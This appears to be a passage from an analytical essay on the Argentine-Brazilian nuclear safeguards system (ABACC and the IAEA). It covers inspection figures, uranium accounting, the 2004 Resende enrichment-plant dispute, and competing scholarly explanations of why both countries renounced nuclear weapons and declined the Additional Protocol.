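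A patient operator could instead steal a little each year. Taking just under 9 kilograms a year from the smaller factory would yield a significant quantity in about nine years. But honest errors should produce surpluses about as often as shortfalls, so inspectors would have reason to suspect a factory that came up short every year.

Inspections must be timely as well as accurate, because late discovery does not deter cheating. The Quadripartite Agreement therefore defines its aim as the "timely detection" of diversion. It concentrates inspections on the material closest to bomb grade by measuring material in effective kilograms. For plutonium this is an ordinary kilogram, but for uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The IAEA may make only one routine inspection a year at a plant whose stock and annual throughput are each no more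 than five effective kilograms. That limit is about 3,100 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent enrichment and about 6 kilograms at 90 per cent.

### The scale of the work

At the end of 2024 ABACC had 75 facilities to check, 50 in Argentina and 25 in Brazil. Eight were power reactors, including one under construction in each country, and five were for enriching uranium. ABACC carried out 112 inspections that year: 48 stocktakings like the one described above, 47 interim or short-notice inspections, and 17 unannounced inspections, 15 of them in Brazil.

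The inspections and design visits took 543 inspector-days, 387 of them in Brazil, although Argentina has twice as many facilities. One reason is that ABACC kept inspectors at the Angra 2 power station almost continuously from April to September, while its operators moved spent fuel into dry storage. Another is the time spent on enrichment plants, which ABACC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) lists as the largest demand on inspectors in Brazil, while in Argentina most of the effort went to power reactors and fuel factories.

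ABACC has since published headline figures for 2025, and they differ little from those for 2024.

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Inspections | 114 | 112 | 119 |
| Inspectors on the list | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| ABACC cameras | 34 | 47 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 49 | 45 |
| Stock, in significant quantities | 4,038 | 4,655 | 4,780 |

The stock of 4,780 significant quantities is measured in a unit that also covers natural uranium and the plutonium in spent fuel. Neither country could make a bomb from these without first enriching the uranium or reprocessing the fuel.

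ABACC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) gives 949 inspector-days for 2019. ABACC reported 889 for 2020, and the figure fell to 543 in 2024, probably because ABACC changed how it counted. The 2020 figure included work before and after each inspection, while for 2024 ABACC listed about 1,200 days of inspectors' "availability" separately.

Dunlap puts ABACC's budget at about $5 million a year, which the two countries split equally. Even if the entire budget had gone to the 114 inspections in 2020, each would have cost less than $45,000. The true cost is somewhat higher because the inspectors' regular employers lose their work while they are away.

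### Shared equipment and separate conclusions

ABACC and the IAEA inspect the same plants, so the Quadripartite Agreement requires them to avoid duplicating work. They inspect together where they can. Of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, 47 belong to ABACC, and both agencies use the recordings. They audit a plant's books with the same software, which ABACC wrote, and they take their samples together from the same randomly chosen items. ABACC also sends its inspection reports to the IAEA.

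Each agency must still reach its own conclusion. The agreement requires the IAEA to check ABACC's findings with its own measurements and observations. The IAEA can ask for extra samples at its own expense and bring its own instruments.

Sharing equipment somewhat weakens this independence. If a shared camera fails, both agencies lose the same recording, and if a plant's staff found a way to hide something from it, they would hide it from both agencies. The agencies monitor some equipment remotely to reduce the risk from breakdowns. Four power stations now send signals to ABACC's headquarters showing whether their safeguards equipment is working, so technicians can repair some faults before the inspectors lose track of the material.

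A liaison committee made up of representatives from the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA oversees these arrangements. ENULA, a Latin American nuclear news site, reports that the committee makes political as well as technical decisions about safeguards in the two countries. It held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro in November 2026.

### When the figures do not match

Most discrepancies probably have ordinary causes, such as a faulty scale or a batch entered twice. The inspectors ask the operator to explain, check the records and measure again. If that fails, the Quadripartite Agreement requires ABACC to report to the IAEA without delay if it believes that a plant may have lost more material than an agreed limit. ABACC must do the same if a change to the seals or barriers around material means that somebody could have removed some.

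The IAEA can then ask for clarification and, if the answers are inadequate, propose a special inspection. This may include places that inspectors do not routinely see, but only if ABACC and the country concerned agree. A refusal could lead to arbitration, which might take months. In an urgent case, the IAEA's board can call on the country to act at once, even if arbitration has not finished.

The board can report a country without proof that anyone has diverted material, but it must first give the country a chance to reassure it. Not requiring proof matters because a government with something to hide would be more likely to obstruct inspectors than to let them find the evidence.

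### The panels at Resende

Brazil tested how much a country could hide from inspectors when it built a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, about 90 miles west of Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses centrifuges Brazil developed itself. In early 2004, IAEA inspectors found parts of the site and its equipment covered. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* reported that Brazilian officials admitted this and said they were protecting industrial secrets. On a visit in April, the inspectors could do little more than watch uranium arrive and leave.

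The refusal came at a bad time. In February President George W. Bush had called for measures to stop more countries from acquiring enrichment plants, and the IAEA was having trouble with inspections in Iran. Brazil's foreign ministry objected to any comparison with such countries, saying in a note that Brazil had complied with ABACC and IAEA safeguards since 1994 (Agência Brasil, *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states*, 2004).

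The Quadripartite Agreement partly supported Brazil's position. It allows a country to request a special material balance area around a sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what crosses the boundary without going inside. But it also requires that the IAEA still be able to do its job. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants, which suggests that other operators had found ways to accommodate inspectors. Brazil had one worry that most of them did not, because half of ABACC's inspectors came from the nuclear industry of Argentina, which also enriched uranium.

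Brazil and the IAEA compromised in the autumn. On 18 October Brazil announced that inspectors could see the pipes and valves while other parts of the centrifuges stayed behind panels, and an IAEA team inspected the visible parts the next day, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors came back in mid-November to check the plant's design. By the end of the month the IAEA and Brazil had agreed on an approach, and MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that the plant would enrich small amounts of uranium for the first six to eight months. Brazil formally opened the plant in May 2006.

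Inspectors can check much of what an enrichment plant does without seeing the machines. Uranium enters the plant as a gas in steel cylinders and leaves as enriched product and "tails", the depleted remainder. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and measure the enrichment of their contents. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium at 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and produces 108 kilograms at 4 per cent and 892 kilograms of tails at 0.3 per cent. The total weight matches, and so does the uranium-235, with 7.0 kilograms going in and 4.3 plus 2.7 coming out. If the operator had secretly removed some highly enriched uranium, the measured output would contain less uranium-235 than the input.

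This calculation would miss uranium that never appeared in the records. If an operator fed in undeclared uranium and removed all of it again, as product and tails, the declared accounts would still balance. Seeing the pipes and valves helps because inspectors can look for connections that should not be there. Dust samples and unannounced visits also make such cheating riskier. But the panels hiding the centrifuges make it much harder for inspectors to count them, estimate how much the plant could enrich, and judge whether its declared output is suspiciously low.

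Hiding equipment also makes it harder to judge a gap in the uranium accounts. Iran Watch's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that inspectors would have to calculate how much uranium was stuck in the hidden equipment and decide whether the amount was plausible. That amount had been fairly small at Brazil's pilot plant, which had few centrifuges. It could be considerable at Resende, where the article put the planned capacity at enough uranium for dozens of bombs a year.

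Critics suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design came from. The Wisconsin Project, which published the same article, cited evidence that Brazil had received help from Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German centrifuge firm and was wanted in Germany for selling blueprints to Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions rumours of a German or Pakistani design, though Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. If the rumours were true, the panels concealed an embarrassing purchase, which is different from diverting uranium. The compromise seems adequate for uranium that Brazil has declared, but it leaves inspectors with fewer ways to notice undeclared uranium.

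### Material that nobody declares

Throughout the system, inspectors can use the accounts to detect missing declared uranium, but not to find a stock that was never recorded. On routine visits, IAEA inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared plants. Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it largely excludes ore and crude concentrate, including material from Brazil's own mines.

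A government that wanted a secret bomb programme would have to divert uranium at an early stage, purify it, turn it into gas and enrich it, either at undeclared plants or by deceiving the inspectors at a declared one. Argentine engineers who know the Brazilian industry might notice missing colleagues or odd purchases, but the Common System gives them no right to search the country. The Additional Protocol, a separate and voluntary agreement with the IAEA, is meant to allow wider searches.

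In the earlier model, d is the chance of catching a cheat in time. The inspections raise d greatly when a government diverts nuclear material from its declared plants, but much less when it builds a secret plant.

### Whether partners would report each other

When two countries inspect each other, outsiders may suspect that they might agree to overlook violations. A joint plan to build bombs seems unlikely, since each neighbour would then have to live with the other's weapons, but tolerance of smaller breaches is more plausible. Both countries benefit from the system's reputation, and a scandal in one would hurt both. An Argentine inspector who is strict at a Brazilian plant one month may also expect Brazilian inspectors to be strict at his own plant the next.

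Argentina let a doubtful explanation of the Cachimbo shafts pass for the sake of good relations. ABACC did not yet exist, and Argentina had no duty to report its doubts. But the same motive could still lead an official to treat a discrepancy as a clerical error.

Defenders of the system reply that each inspector has a reason to be strict, which Feu Alvim and Guimarães called a "natural motivation for avoiding proliferation" in the neighbouring country. Brazilian diplomats make the same point with the phrase "neighbours watching neighbours", which appears in a speech published by FUNAG, a foundation attached to the foreign ministry. The inspectors' expertise makes this motive more useful, because an engineer who runs a similar plant at home is hard to fool.

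Each country's motive to expose a breach by the other depends on how dangerous it thinks the other's bomb would be. If Argentina seriously feared Brazil, it would have strong reason to expose a breach. If that fear was never great, or has faded over three decades of friendly relations, Argentina has less reason to do so and is more tempted to avoid a quarrel. The argument from self-interest is therefore strongest for rivals who still distrust each other.

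IAEA participation does not depend on friendship between Argentina and Brazil. To hide a breach at a declared plant, the two countries would have to deceive inspectors from elsewhere who take their own samples and draw their own conclusions. The IAEA has also been willing to quarrel with one of them, as it did with Brazil for most of 2004. Its participation protects much less well against a secret plant, because an Argentine official who heard rumours of one in Brazil could keep quiet without falsifying any measurements.

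## Whether each renounced because the other did

How much Argentina and Brazil feared each other matters for explaining both why they renounced nuclear weapons and how strictly they inspect each other. If neither was much afraid, they may have renounced them at the same time for reasons that had little to do with each other.

### What one would expect to find

If Argentina and Brazil each gave up the option of nuclear weapons only because the other did, confidential papers should show officials in each country fearing that the other would build a bomb. Their offers should have come with conditions. Each country should also have taken steps toward renunciation soon after the other did, and stalled when the other stalled.

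Both countries made conditional offers. In 1977 Argentina agreed to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco and postpone its reprocessing plant if Brazil did the same, and for years Brazil would follow that treaty only if every other country in the region joined. But a government can insist that its neighbour sign a treaty without fearing that the neighbour will build a bomb, and these conditions may have protected the two governments from embarrassment more than from attack. Doyle (1999), in *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*, summarises an October 1998 workshop at which officials and scholars from Argentina, Brazil and the United States reviewed the history. He notes that while both countries stayed outside the NPT, nobody could single either of them out for refusing to join. If one had joined, the other would have been exposed to that criticism.

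The two countries signed their joint agreements on the same day, so the steps each took alone are more useful for judging whether one acted because the other did. Argentina opened Pilcaniyeu to a Brazilian visit in 1987 without requiring one in return. Collor renounced peaceful nuclear explosions at the United Nations two months before he and Menem reached any agreement. Argentina joined the NPT more than three years before Brazil. In each case the government had some reason to expect the other to follow, but it did not wait. Both countries also cut nuclear projects in 1990, when inflation was out of control in both, and a shared shortage of money would explain the timing without any bargain.

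Fear is therefore the best test of the three, and it is also what the main explanations disagree about.

### Insurance against the neighbour

João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan are most closely associated with the view that Argentina and Brazil escaped from a security dilemma. Resende-Santos, whom Spektor quotes, wrote that each country wanted nuclear technology as "an insurance policy against the other's nuclear ambitions". In his account, strategists on both sides had concluded by 1976 that both countries could build a bomb. The best evidence for this view is the war planning, the quarrel over the river and the start of both secret enrichment programmes in about 1978. But Carter also signed his export law that year, which weakens the evidence from timing.

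In the summary of *The Origins of Security Cooperation in the Southern Cone*, first published in 2002, Resende-Santos (2018) attributes the settlement of 1979–80 to strategic pressures and to pressures within the armed forces, which moved the two countries towards peace "independently but simultaneously". He does not claim that each country renounced nuclear weapons because the other did. Even if fear of the neighbour helped to start the nuclear programmes, something else may have ended them.

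Kupchan emphasises Argentina's weakness. It nearly fought Chile in 1978, lost to Britain in 1982 and could no longer afford its nuclear programme. Brazil was poor too but was pulling ahead, so Argentina sought an agreement that would bind its stronger neighbour. This explains why Argentina made most of the overtures in the 1980s, but it explains the earlier period less well. Mallea and colleagues found that Brazil was responsible for three of the four attempts to draft a nuclear agreement before 1980, in 1967, 1972 and 1979. They also found that Brazil's generals felt weak too. Inflation and foreign debt were rising, and the generals worried that the crowds who had helped drive Argentina's military from power would inspire Brazilians to do the same.

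### A rivalry that stayed political

John Redick, Mitchell Reiss, James Doyle and Paulo Wrobel accept that the two armed forces distrusted each other but deny that this produced a nuclear arms race. Their best evidence is how the people involved described the rivalry. Doyle, summarizing the 1998 workshop, wrote that cooperation was possible because the countries' security concerns about each other "were never overriding". Roberto Ornstein, the Argentine nuclear official, told the 2012 meeting in Rio de Janeiro that the two atomic energy commissions had competed much as sports teams do.

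In Redick's account, the change was in how the two countries saw the outside world. The Stimson Center, which published his *Nuclear Illusions* in 1995, summarises the change as giving up the illusion that either country could have an "independent" nuclear policy. Giaever and Schofield (2016) go further and argue that the rivalry had been fading since the nineteenth century, and that the grounds for security concerns had disappeared years before Mercosur. Their argument is difficult to reconcile with the fact that the two armies were still planning to fight each other in the 1970s.

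This group and Resende-Santos disagree less than the labels suggest. Doyle writes that rivalry and mutual suspicion were part of the reason both countries kept a nuclear option in the 1960s and 1970s. He and Resende-Santos disagree mainly about how much rivalry and suspicion mattered.

### A shield against outsiders

Spektor and Rodrigo Mallea make foreign pressure central to their explanation. Both governments thought the rules on nuclear trade were unfair and intrusive, and they could resist them better together. If they could vouch for each other, they could answer foreigners who suspected an arms race and keep refusing to join the NPT.

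Argentina proposed mutual inspections in May 1985. *“A verification cotton” between crystals*, the 2025 history of the inspection proposals, reports that Alfonsín's main aim was to give the rest of the world "sufficient guarantees" that the programmes were peaceful without having to join the NPT. On this reading, the inspections were meant mainly to reassure the United States and the IAEA, rather than Brazil.

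The shield was supposed to keep out full-scope IAEA safeguards, so it explains why Argentina and Brazil resisted them together better than it explains why both accepted them in 1991. Doyle provides a plausible reason. In October 1989 Argentine and Brazilian officials met American experts at a conference in Montevideo, and several participants in the later workshop thought it had helped to convince the officials that a purely bilateral system would not get foreign export controls lifted. By the late 1980s West Germany, France and Britain were also starting to demand full-scope safeguards from their customers. With no lenient suppliers left, the two countries could concede with more dignity by going to the IAEA together.

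Argentina's and Brazil's decisions depended on each other in an unusual way. When one of two holdouts gives in, foreign pressure falls entirely on the other. One country's renunciation would then make it harder for its rival to keep refusing, and so make the rival's renunciation more likely, even if neither feared the other's bomb.

### Explanations from inside the two countries

Other scholars look for the reasons in domestic politics. Etel Solingen argues that leaders who want to open their economies to foreign trade and investment have good reason to give up nuclear ambiguity, which frightens lenders and suppliers. Events in 1989–91 fit her argument. Menem and Collor both won elections by promising to end inflation, and finance officials in both countries regarded the nuclear programmes as an obstacle to growth. Menem considered privatising a large part of Argentina's programme. But the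 two countries signed their first nuclear agreement in 1980, when Brazil still had a heavily protected economy and generals ran both countries.

The same objection applies to the argument that presidents wanted nuclear agreements in order to control their own armed forces. Sotomayor's *Civil-Military Affairs and Security Institutions in the Southern Cone* (2018) argues that civilian leaders deliberately founded joint security institutions for this purpose. Michael Barletta, who studied Brazil's military programme, also points to civil-military relations. The best evidence for this view is Collor's opening of the military laboratories. Civilian control explains much of what happened in 1990, but very little about the 1980 agreement, which officers on both sides made themselves.

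Jacques Hymans argues that leaders want a bomb when their image of their own nation combines intense pride with fear of a particular enemy. In his view, Argentina's leaders had the pride without the fear, so they insisted on nuclear independence and refused the NPT but had no strong wish for a weapon. This explanation fits Argentina's behaviour, perhaps too neatly, because that behaviour is often the main evidence of what the leaders felt. Januário (2017), in *A construção da cooperação entre Argentina e Brasil na área nuclear (1985/1991)*, makes the related argument that the two countries recognised in each other the same desire for autonomy and development. She offers this as a foundation for cooperation, not as its direct cause.

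Isabella Alcañiz and Sara Kutchesfahani give more credit to scientists and officials. Many nuclear specialists from the two countries had trained together in Europe and the United States, met at conferences and kept in touch. Spektor reports that neither side's scientists ever seriously considered that the other country might want a weapon. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who helped draft the Common System and later became ABACC's secretary, recalled that the drafters already knew one another from a training course. But the specialists did not make the main decisions. They had expected the two national commissions to inspect each other directly, and the presidents surprised them by asking for a new organisation.

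Few of these explanations exclude the others, and some recent work combines them. *Un arduo camino a la cooperación* considers the type of government, the distance between the two ruling elites, the regional balance of power and the role of the United States. To help judge whether each country's renunciation depended on the other's, the second column below gives what each explanation would lead one to expect if the neighbour had refused to renounce. These entries are inferred from the arguments, since most of the scholars do not put the question this way.

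| Explanation | If the neighbour had refused |
|---|---|
| Security dilemma (Resende-Santos, Kupchan) | Each country keeps its own programme as insurance |
| Political rivalry only (Redick, Reiss, Doyle, Wrobel) | Neither has a strong security reason to build a bomb |
| Shield against outsiders (Spektor, Mallea) | Both go on resisting foreign rules for as long as they can afford to |
| Open economies (Solingen) | A government that wants foreign investment probably renounces anyway |
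| National self-image (Hymans) | Leaders build no bomb but may still reject inspectors |
| Networks of specialists (Alcañiz, Kutchesfahani) | Visits continue, but nobody can set up joint inspections |
| Control of the armed forces (Sotomayor, Barletta) | Presidents still want to restrain their officers but have a weaker argument |

Only the security dilemma makes the rival's bomb the main reason for holding on.

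### What Spektor found

Spektor had better evidence than most earlier writers, including the 2012 meeting, its declassified cables and more than a hundred hours of interviews. In 2015 he reported "no compelling evidence" that Brazilian officials had limited their programme because they expected Argentina to do the same. He found that Brazil's leaders did not consider Argentina's nuclear progress threatening enough to need a response aimed at it.

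These findings are separate, and the second is stronger evidence against conditional restraint. A Brazilian official could have held back because a Brazilian advance would provoke an Argentine one, or because Argentina's restraint made a Brazilian bomb unnecessary. Spektor's phrase about compelling evidence concerns only the first reason. But an official who was not worried by Argentine progress also had little need for reassurance from Argentina's restraint.

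This finding warrants some caution. Spektor says that documents about Brazil's secret programme are scarce, and most of the Brazilians at the 2012 meeting were diplomats, who might have remembered the period differently from air force officers. In a chapter for the volume on that meeting, Spektor, Nicholas Wheeler and Dani Nedal also describe how Brazil stepped up enrichment after the news of Pilcaniyeu, which fits poorly with the finding. The two accounts could both be true if the people running the programme wanted to catch up for reasons of prestige and budget, while the people above them did not feel threatened. The chapter gives some support to this explanation, since it reports no sign that the competition spread from technology to security.

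### Signs of fear

Several pieces of evidence count against this calm picture. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) reports that in September 1982 US intelligence analysts warned that if one country in the region built a nuclear device, another might try to get nuclear weapons as fast as it could. Mallea and colleagues say that the Argentine and Brazilian intelligence services also thought a competitive spiral was a real possibility. These were forecasts of what one country would do if the other built a device. Neither did, so nobody can check them, and analysts have a professional bias towards warning.

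Both countries planned seriously for war with each other. Luiz Felipe Lampreia recalled that Brazil's officers trained for a scenario called the Beta Plan, which assumed that a war would most likely come from Argentina. Under its Pampa Plan, Argentina avoided building roads in the provinces near Brazil so that an invading army could not use them, a serious sacrifice that it would not have made for show. However, Oscar Camilión, the former ambassador, said that the policy began to change under President Arturo Frondizi, who governed from 1958 to 1962, well before either country had a secret enrichment plant.

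Ornstein's less flattering explanation for such plans was that armed forces need a likely enemy to justify their budgets. As a naval officer, he had once played the commander of the Brazilian fleet in an exercise, and his task was to sink the whole Argentine navy. He asked the meeting whether his colleagues were supposed to prepare for a war against Uruguay instead. By 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war.

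The two sides also disagreed about which of them was stronger. Stuenkel, in *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry*, writes that Brazilian officials thought Argentina far stronger militarily, while an Argentine at the 2012 meeting said his country had expected the Brazilians to stroll into Buenos Aires. Stuenkel also recounts a 1985 briefing on Brazil's nuclear activities, at which the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, asked whether Brazil would be "prepared to react" to an Argentine nuclear attack. His question is probably the clearest sign of nuclear fear at the top of either government. But Neves was elderly and, according to the witnesses, more suspicious of Argentina than his successor was, and he died before he could act on his fear.

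Some Argentines had similar thoughts. In 1973 the journalist Mariano Grondona argued in the newspaper *La Nación* that Argentina should research an atomic bomb to make up for Brazil's greater size and wealth. Camilión, who named nobody, thought it likely that some people in Argentine nuclear policy had seen the programme as a possible way to balance a more populous neighbour.

Argentina's repeated requests are harder to dismiss. In September 1976 it proposed a joint declaration to dispel doubts about both countries' aims, and Brazil turned it down. It then took up Findley's idea of mutual inspection, offered bilateral controls in May 1985 and suggested a wider South American inspectorate in 1986. A country with no worries about its neighbour would not need to keep asking to inspect its plants. Argentina persisted largely because it wanted the inspections as a shield, visible to foreigners,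 but that was not its only reason. The 2025 history lists preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in the region among the aims of the 1986 proposal. That proposal followed public statements by former Brazilian military ministers that Brazil would have its first bomb in 1990.

Argentine officials were worried again in the 2000s, when Brazil expanded its enrichment work and some senior Brazilians talked loosely about nuclear weapons. In December 2009 the US embassy in Buenos Aires reported what Argentine officials had said their country would do in the "unlikely event" that Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapons capability. They said Argentina would not build a bomb but would show what it could do by building some advanced, peaceful nuclear technology, perhaps a nuclear-powered icebreaker. The officials had a strong incentive to tell American diplomats this, but Spektor's account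 of the cable is still the most direct evidence available of how one country thought it would respond to the other's defection.

### A bomb, an option or an inspection

The claim that each country renounced because the other did can mean at least three things. The strongest version is that each would otherwise have built a bomb. A weaker one is that each would otherwise have kept the option of building one. It can also mean only that neither would have let inspectors into its secret plants unless the other did too.

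Little evidence supports the first version. From about 1978 to 1990 both countries did enrichment work outside safeguards, and neither had made a binding promise to the other. Those twelve years come close to testing what would happen without mutual renunciation, and neither government decided to build a weapon. Doyle mentions that in 1967 Brazil's nuclear commission ordered a study of whether the country could make one, and the air force later drilled its shafts at Cachimbo. José Goldemberg, Collor's science secretary, believed that air force engineers would eventually have designed a device. These facts show that parts of the Brazilian state were interested in a weapon, but not that Argentina's conduct held Brazil back, since Brazil also lacked the material and the money.

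The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Brazil's Secret Nuclear Program* (1994) argued instead that the two countries must have reached some unwritten agreement, because both might already be able to make enough material for a bomb comparable to the one dropped on Hiroshima and each knew of the other's progress. The inference is weak because the outcome would have looked the same if neither government had wanted a bomb and there had been nothing to agree about. Argentina's enrichment plant was also far less productive than the argument requires.

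It is harder to know what would have happened if one of them had built a weapon. After the defeat in the Falklands, some Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help win control of the islands. Spektor, Wheeler and Nedal asked how Brazil would have reacted if Argentina had built a weapon to bargain with Britain, and could not find a clear answer. Brazil supported Argentina's claim and disliked the British military presence in the South Atlantic, so it might have been more tolerant than one would expect. It might also have felt that it had to build its own. During the twelve years without a bomb, each country lived next to a neighbour that kept its options open, so those years do not show how either would have responded to a neighbour with a weapon.

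The second version, that each would have kept the option open, is more plausible, especially for Brazil. Soares, Januário and Valdivieso (2020), in *La cooperación nuclear Argentino Brasileña*, attribute Brazil's reluctance to successive governments' pursuit of power and sovereignty. Those governments were willing to cooperate with Argentina but not to share sensitive knowledge in a deeper partnership. Having refused inspections in 1985, Brazil would have found it easier to keep refusing if Argentina had also kept its plants closed. Ricupero recalled that Brazilian opponents softened once their country had caught up, which also suggests that at least some of them cared how Brazil compared with Argentina.

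The case that Argentina renounced because Brazil did is weaker. Participants in the 1998 workshop agreed that after 1989 the Argentine government strongly believed that nuclear ambiguity stood in the way of better relations with the United States. Washington was also making offers to Argentina that didn't depend on Brazil's consent. By late 1988, Doyle writes, it was offering each country supercomputers, nuclear safety equipment and satellite technology in return for further commitments. Menem wanted American goodwill badly enough that he might well have given up the nuclear option alone, though perhaps a few years later.

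It is also unclear what "keeping the option" would have meant in practice. Both countries kept their enrichment plants anyway, so going without an agreement would mainly have preserved their secrecy and their legal freedom. These had some value, because a country could have used them to restart a programme later, but Brazil would probably have had much the same centrifuges with or without the agreement.

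The third version has the best support, although part of it is true almost by definition. Argentina was never going to let Brazilian engineers inspect Pilcaniyeu while Brazil kept Aramar closed. It is less obvious whether either country would have accepted full-scope safeguards from the IAEA alone. Both had refused them for two decades, and they finally accepted them together, with a joint agency as intermediary between them and the IAEA. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer and safeguards expert, compared the agency to cotton packed between two crystals.

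The joint agency also helped keep inspections from causing disputes between the two governments. Specialists had first planned for the national commissions to inspect each other directly, which would have made every discrepancy an accusation by one government against the other. The negotiators recognised this danger and created an independent organisation to avoid it. Their precaution suggests at least some mutual suspicion, but the worry was about quarrels, which fall far short of war.

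Menem's government might have accepted full-scope safeguards even if Brazil had not, to please Washington. Brazil probably would not have accepted them alone. Its diplomats and officers had spent years insisting on equal treatment, and few things would have been harder for them to defend at home than foreign inspectors at Aramar while Argentina kept Pilcaniyeu closed to inspection.

### What this means for the price

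If Argentina and Brazil each saw little danger in being the only one without a weapons option, the other's promise did little to reduce the burden of renouncing. That burden was still small, but the case cannot then be used to estimate how much renouncing together would reduce it for two rivals that feared each other.

Renouncing together may still have reduced the political harm of accepting inspection, which the earlier model leaves out. Suppose, with the same invented numbers and a loss of only 1 from being left behind, that letting inspectors in does a government 3 units of political harm if it acts alone and 1 if its neighbour does the same. The price of renouncing is then 3 alone and 0 with an honest neighbour. Of that saving of 3, only 1 comes from greater safety, and the other 2 come from not having to explain at home why one's own country has accepted inspectors and the neighbour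 has not.

This explanation would account for most of what happened. It fits the two countries' long refusal of inspections, Brazil's sensitivity about equal treatment, the readiness of both to accept the IAEA once they could do so together, and the scarcity of documents expressing fear. How much easier restraint becomes when a rival does the same depends on how proud the two countries are and how they regard the inspectors, so there is no reason to expect an effect of the same size between other rivals.

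### Whether early contact had already reduced the fear

A defender of conditional restraint can reply that fear was low in the 1980s because the two countries had been talking since the 1970s. If so, historians who look for fear in papers from 1985 are looking after the talks had begun to reduce it.

Argentina's 1978 announcement that it would build a reprocessing plant is a good test because the witnesses remembered it differently. Lampreia called it perhaps the most anxious moment in the whole relationship. Camilión, who was in Brasília at the time, never heard anyone senior in the Brazilian foreign ministry mention it. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves agreed that there was some anxiety but said it passed quickly, partly because Brazilian technicians visited the site at Ezeiza and could see how small the plant was. His account supports the reply, since contact between specialists helped ease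 the anxiety.

Some evidence points the other way. Argentina publicly supported Brazil's German reactors in 1977, when contact had barely started and the river dispute was unsettled, so the Argentine government was already fairly relaxed about a very large Brazilian programme. The early exchanges also left out the secret plants, which gave the most reason for fear.

A subtler form of the reply, and one harder to answer, is that officials in Brasília may have felt calm only because they believed that Argentina was holding back. Visits and letters could persuade a government that its neighbour was not building a bomb, but they could not make a neighbour's bomb less dangerous. Brazil's restraint would then have depended on Argentina's even if nobody wrote this down, since an Argentine engineer or a Brazilian diplomat would have recorded his fear only if the other side had given him cause. Luis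 Garasino, an Argentine military affairs journalist, suggested something like this in 1974. He thought that both countries could in theory build a bomb and that neither had decided to, because a bomb would upset the balance between them.

The best test of this is how each country acted when it had reason to suspect the other. After Argentina revealed Pilcaniyeu in 1983, Brazil sped up its own enrichment, but its diplomats also suggested that both countries give up nuclear explosions. After the Brazilian talk of a bomb by 1990, Argentina proposed a regional inspectorate. Neves, who asked about an Argentine nuclear attack, had also promised Alfonsín in February 1985 to work towards mutual inspections, according to Doyle. Sarney seems to have been less suspicious, but he turned the inspections down. His dependence on the army is enough to explain that.

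In each of these cases, suspicion made someone more interested in checking on the neighbour or in binding both countries, but it never led a government to order a bomb. The alarms were mild, however. Pilcaniyeu had enriched very little uranium, and Brazil had no bomb to put in the shafts at Cachimbo. Spektor, Wheeler and Nedal wonder whether the two governments would have stayed so calm if either discovery had involved production on an industrial scale. Neither programme reached that point, so their history cannot show how much each country's restraint would have been worth to the other if it had.

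## How the arrangement has held, and why other rivals have not copied it

Argentina and Brazil have been under full-scope safeguards since March 1994, and neither has left any of its nuclear agreements. In that time, both countries have elected governments of the left and the right, some of their presidents have openly disliked each other, and Brazil has spent heavily on a naval reactor. Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in May that the IAEA had consistently found no diversion of declared nuclear material.

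The arrangement is clearly stable in ordinary conditions, but its record is weaker evidence of how it would cope with strain. If neither government much wanted a bomb in 1990, keeping the promise has required little sacrifice since. The two countries faced a harder test when the IAEA offered a stricter kind of inspection that would have required both to give something up, and they declined it. Brazil's navy created another test by building a reactor whose fuel inspectors cannot track in the usual way.

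Money has been short at times, but not short enough to threaten the inspections. Kassenova (2016) reports in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* that Brazil owed the IAEA 16 million euros and another 2 million dollars in September 2015. That was several times ABACC's yearly budget. Argentina owed 2.2 million euros and had paid most of it by the following August.

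### The Additional Protocol

ABACC and the IAEA check the uranium that the two countries declare, but have few ways of finding undeclared uranium. The Additional Protocol is meant to fill that gap. A country that signs a full version tells the IAEA about its nuclear research, uranium production and nuclear trade, and lets inspectors into places they do not routinely see. India's version, which the IAEA approved in 2009, covers only exports and gives inspectors no such access.

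Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out new controls until the nuclear powers had taken significant steps to reduce their arsenals, according to Costa's *Diplomacia nuclear e inserção internacional* (2025). Since Brazil has no influence over when that happens, the condition amounts to an open-ended refusal.

Kassenova thinks both countries worry less about disarmament than about rich countries using non-proliferation as a reason to keep nuclear technology from poorer ones, as they remember the United States doing in the 1970s and 1980s. Costa puts more weight on the nationalist politicians who gained power in the 2000s and saw nuclear technology as a way to achieve growth and, especially in Brazil, international status. Brazil also had industrial secrets to protect, as the dispute over the panels at Resende had shown.

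Another quarrel with the IAEA, which peaked in 2012 and 2013, supports the view that Brazil distrusts inspectors' discretion. The agency wanted to use all the information it had to judge each country as a whole instead of plant by plant. Brazil asked how the agency would use intelligence from other governments, and objected to vague criteria such as a country's "level of cooperation with the Agency". It mostly relented once the IAEA confirmed that the new method created no extra duties, did not replace the Additional Protocol, and would not involve guessing at a government's intentions.

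Argentina, like Brazil, has not signed the protocol, but with less conviction. It sells research reactors abroad, and customers and suppliers might trust it more if it signed. Advisers to President Mauricio Macri, who took office in December 2015, favoured signing. In March 2016 Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and security specialists, replied that signing without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built 25 years earlier. Macri's government did not sign.

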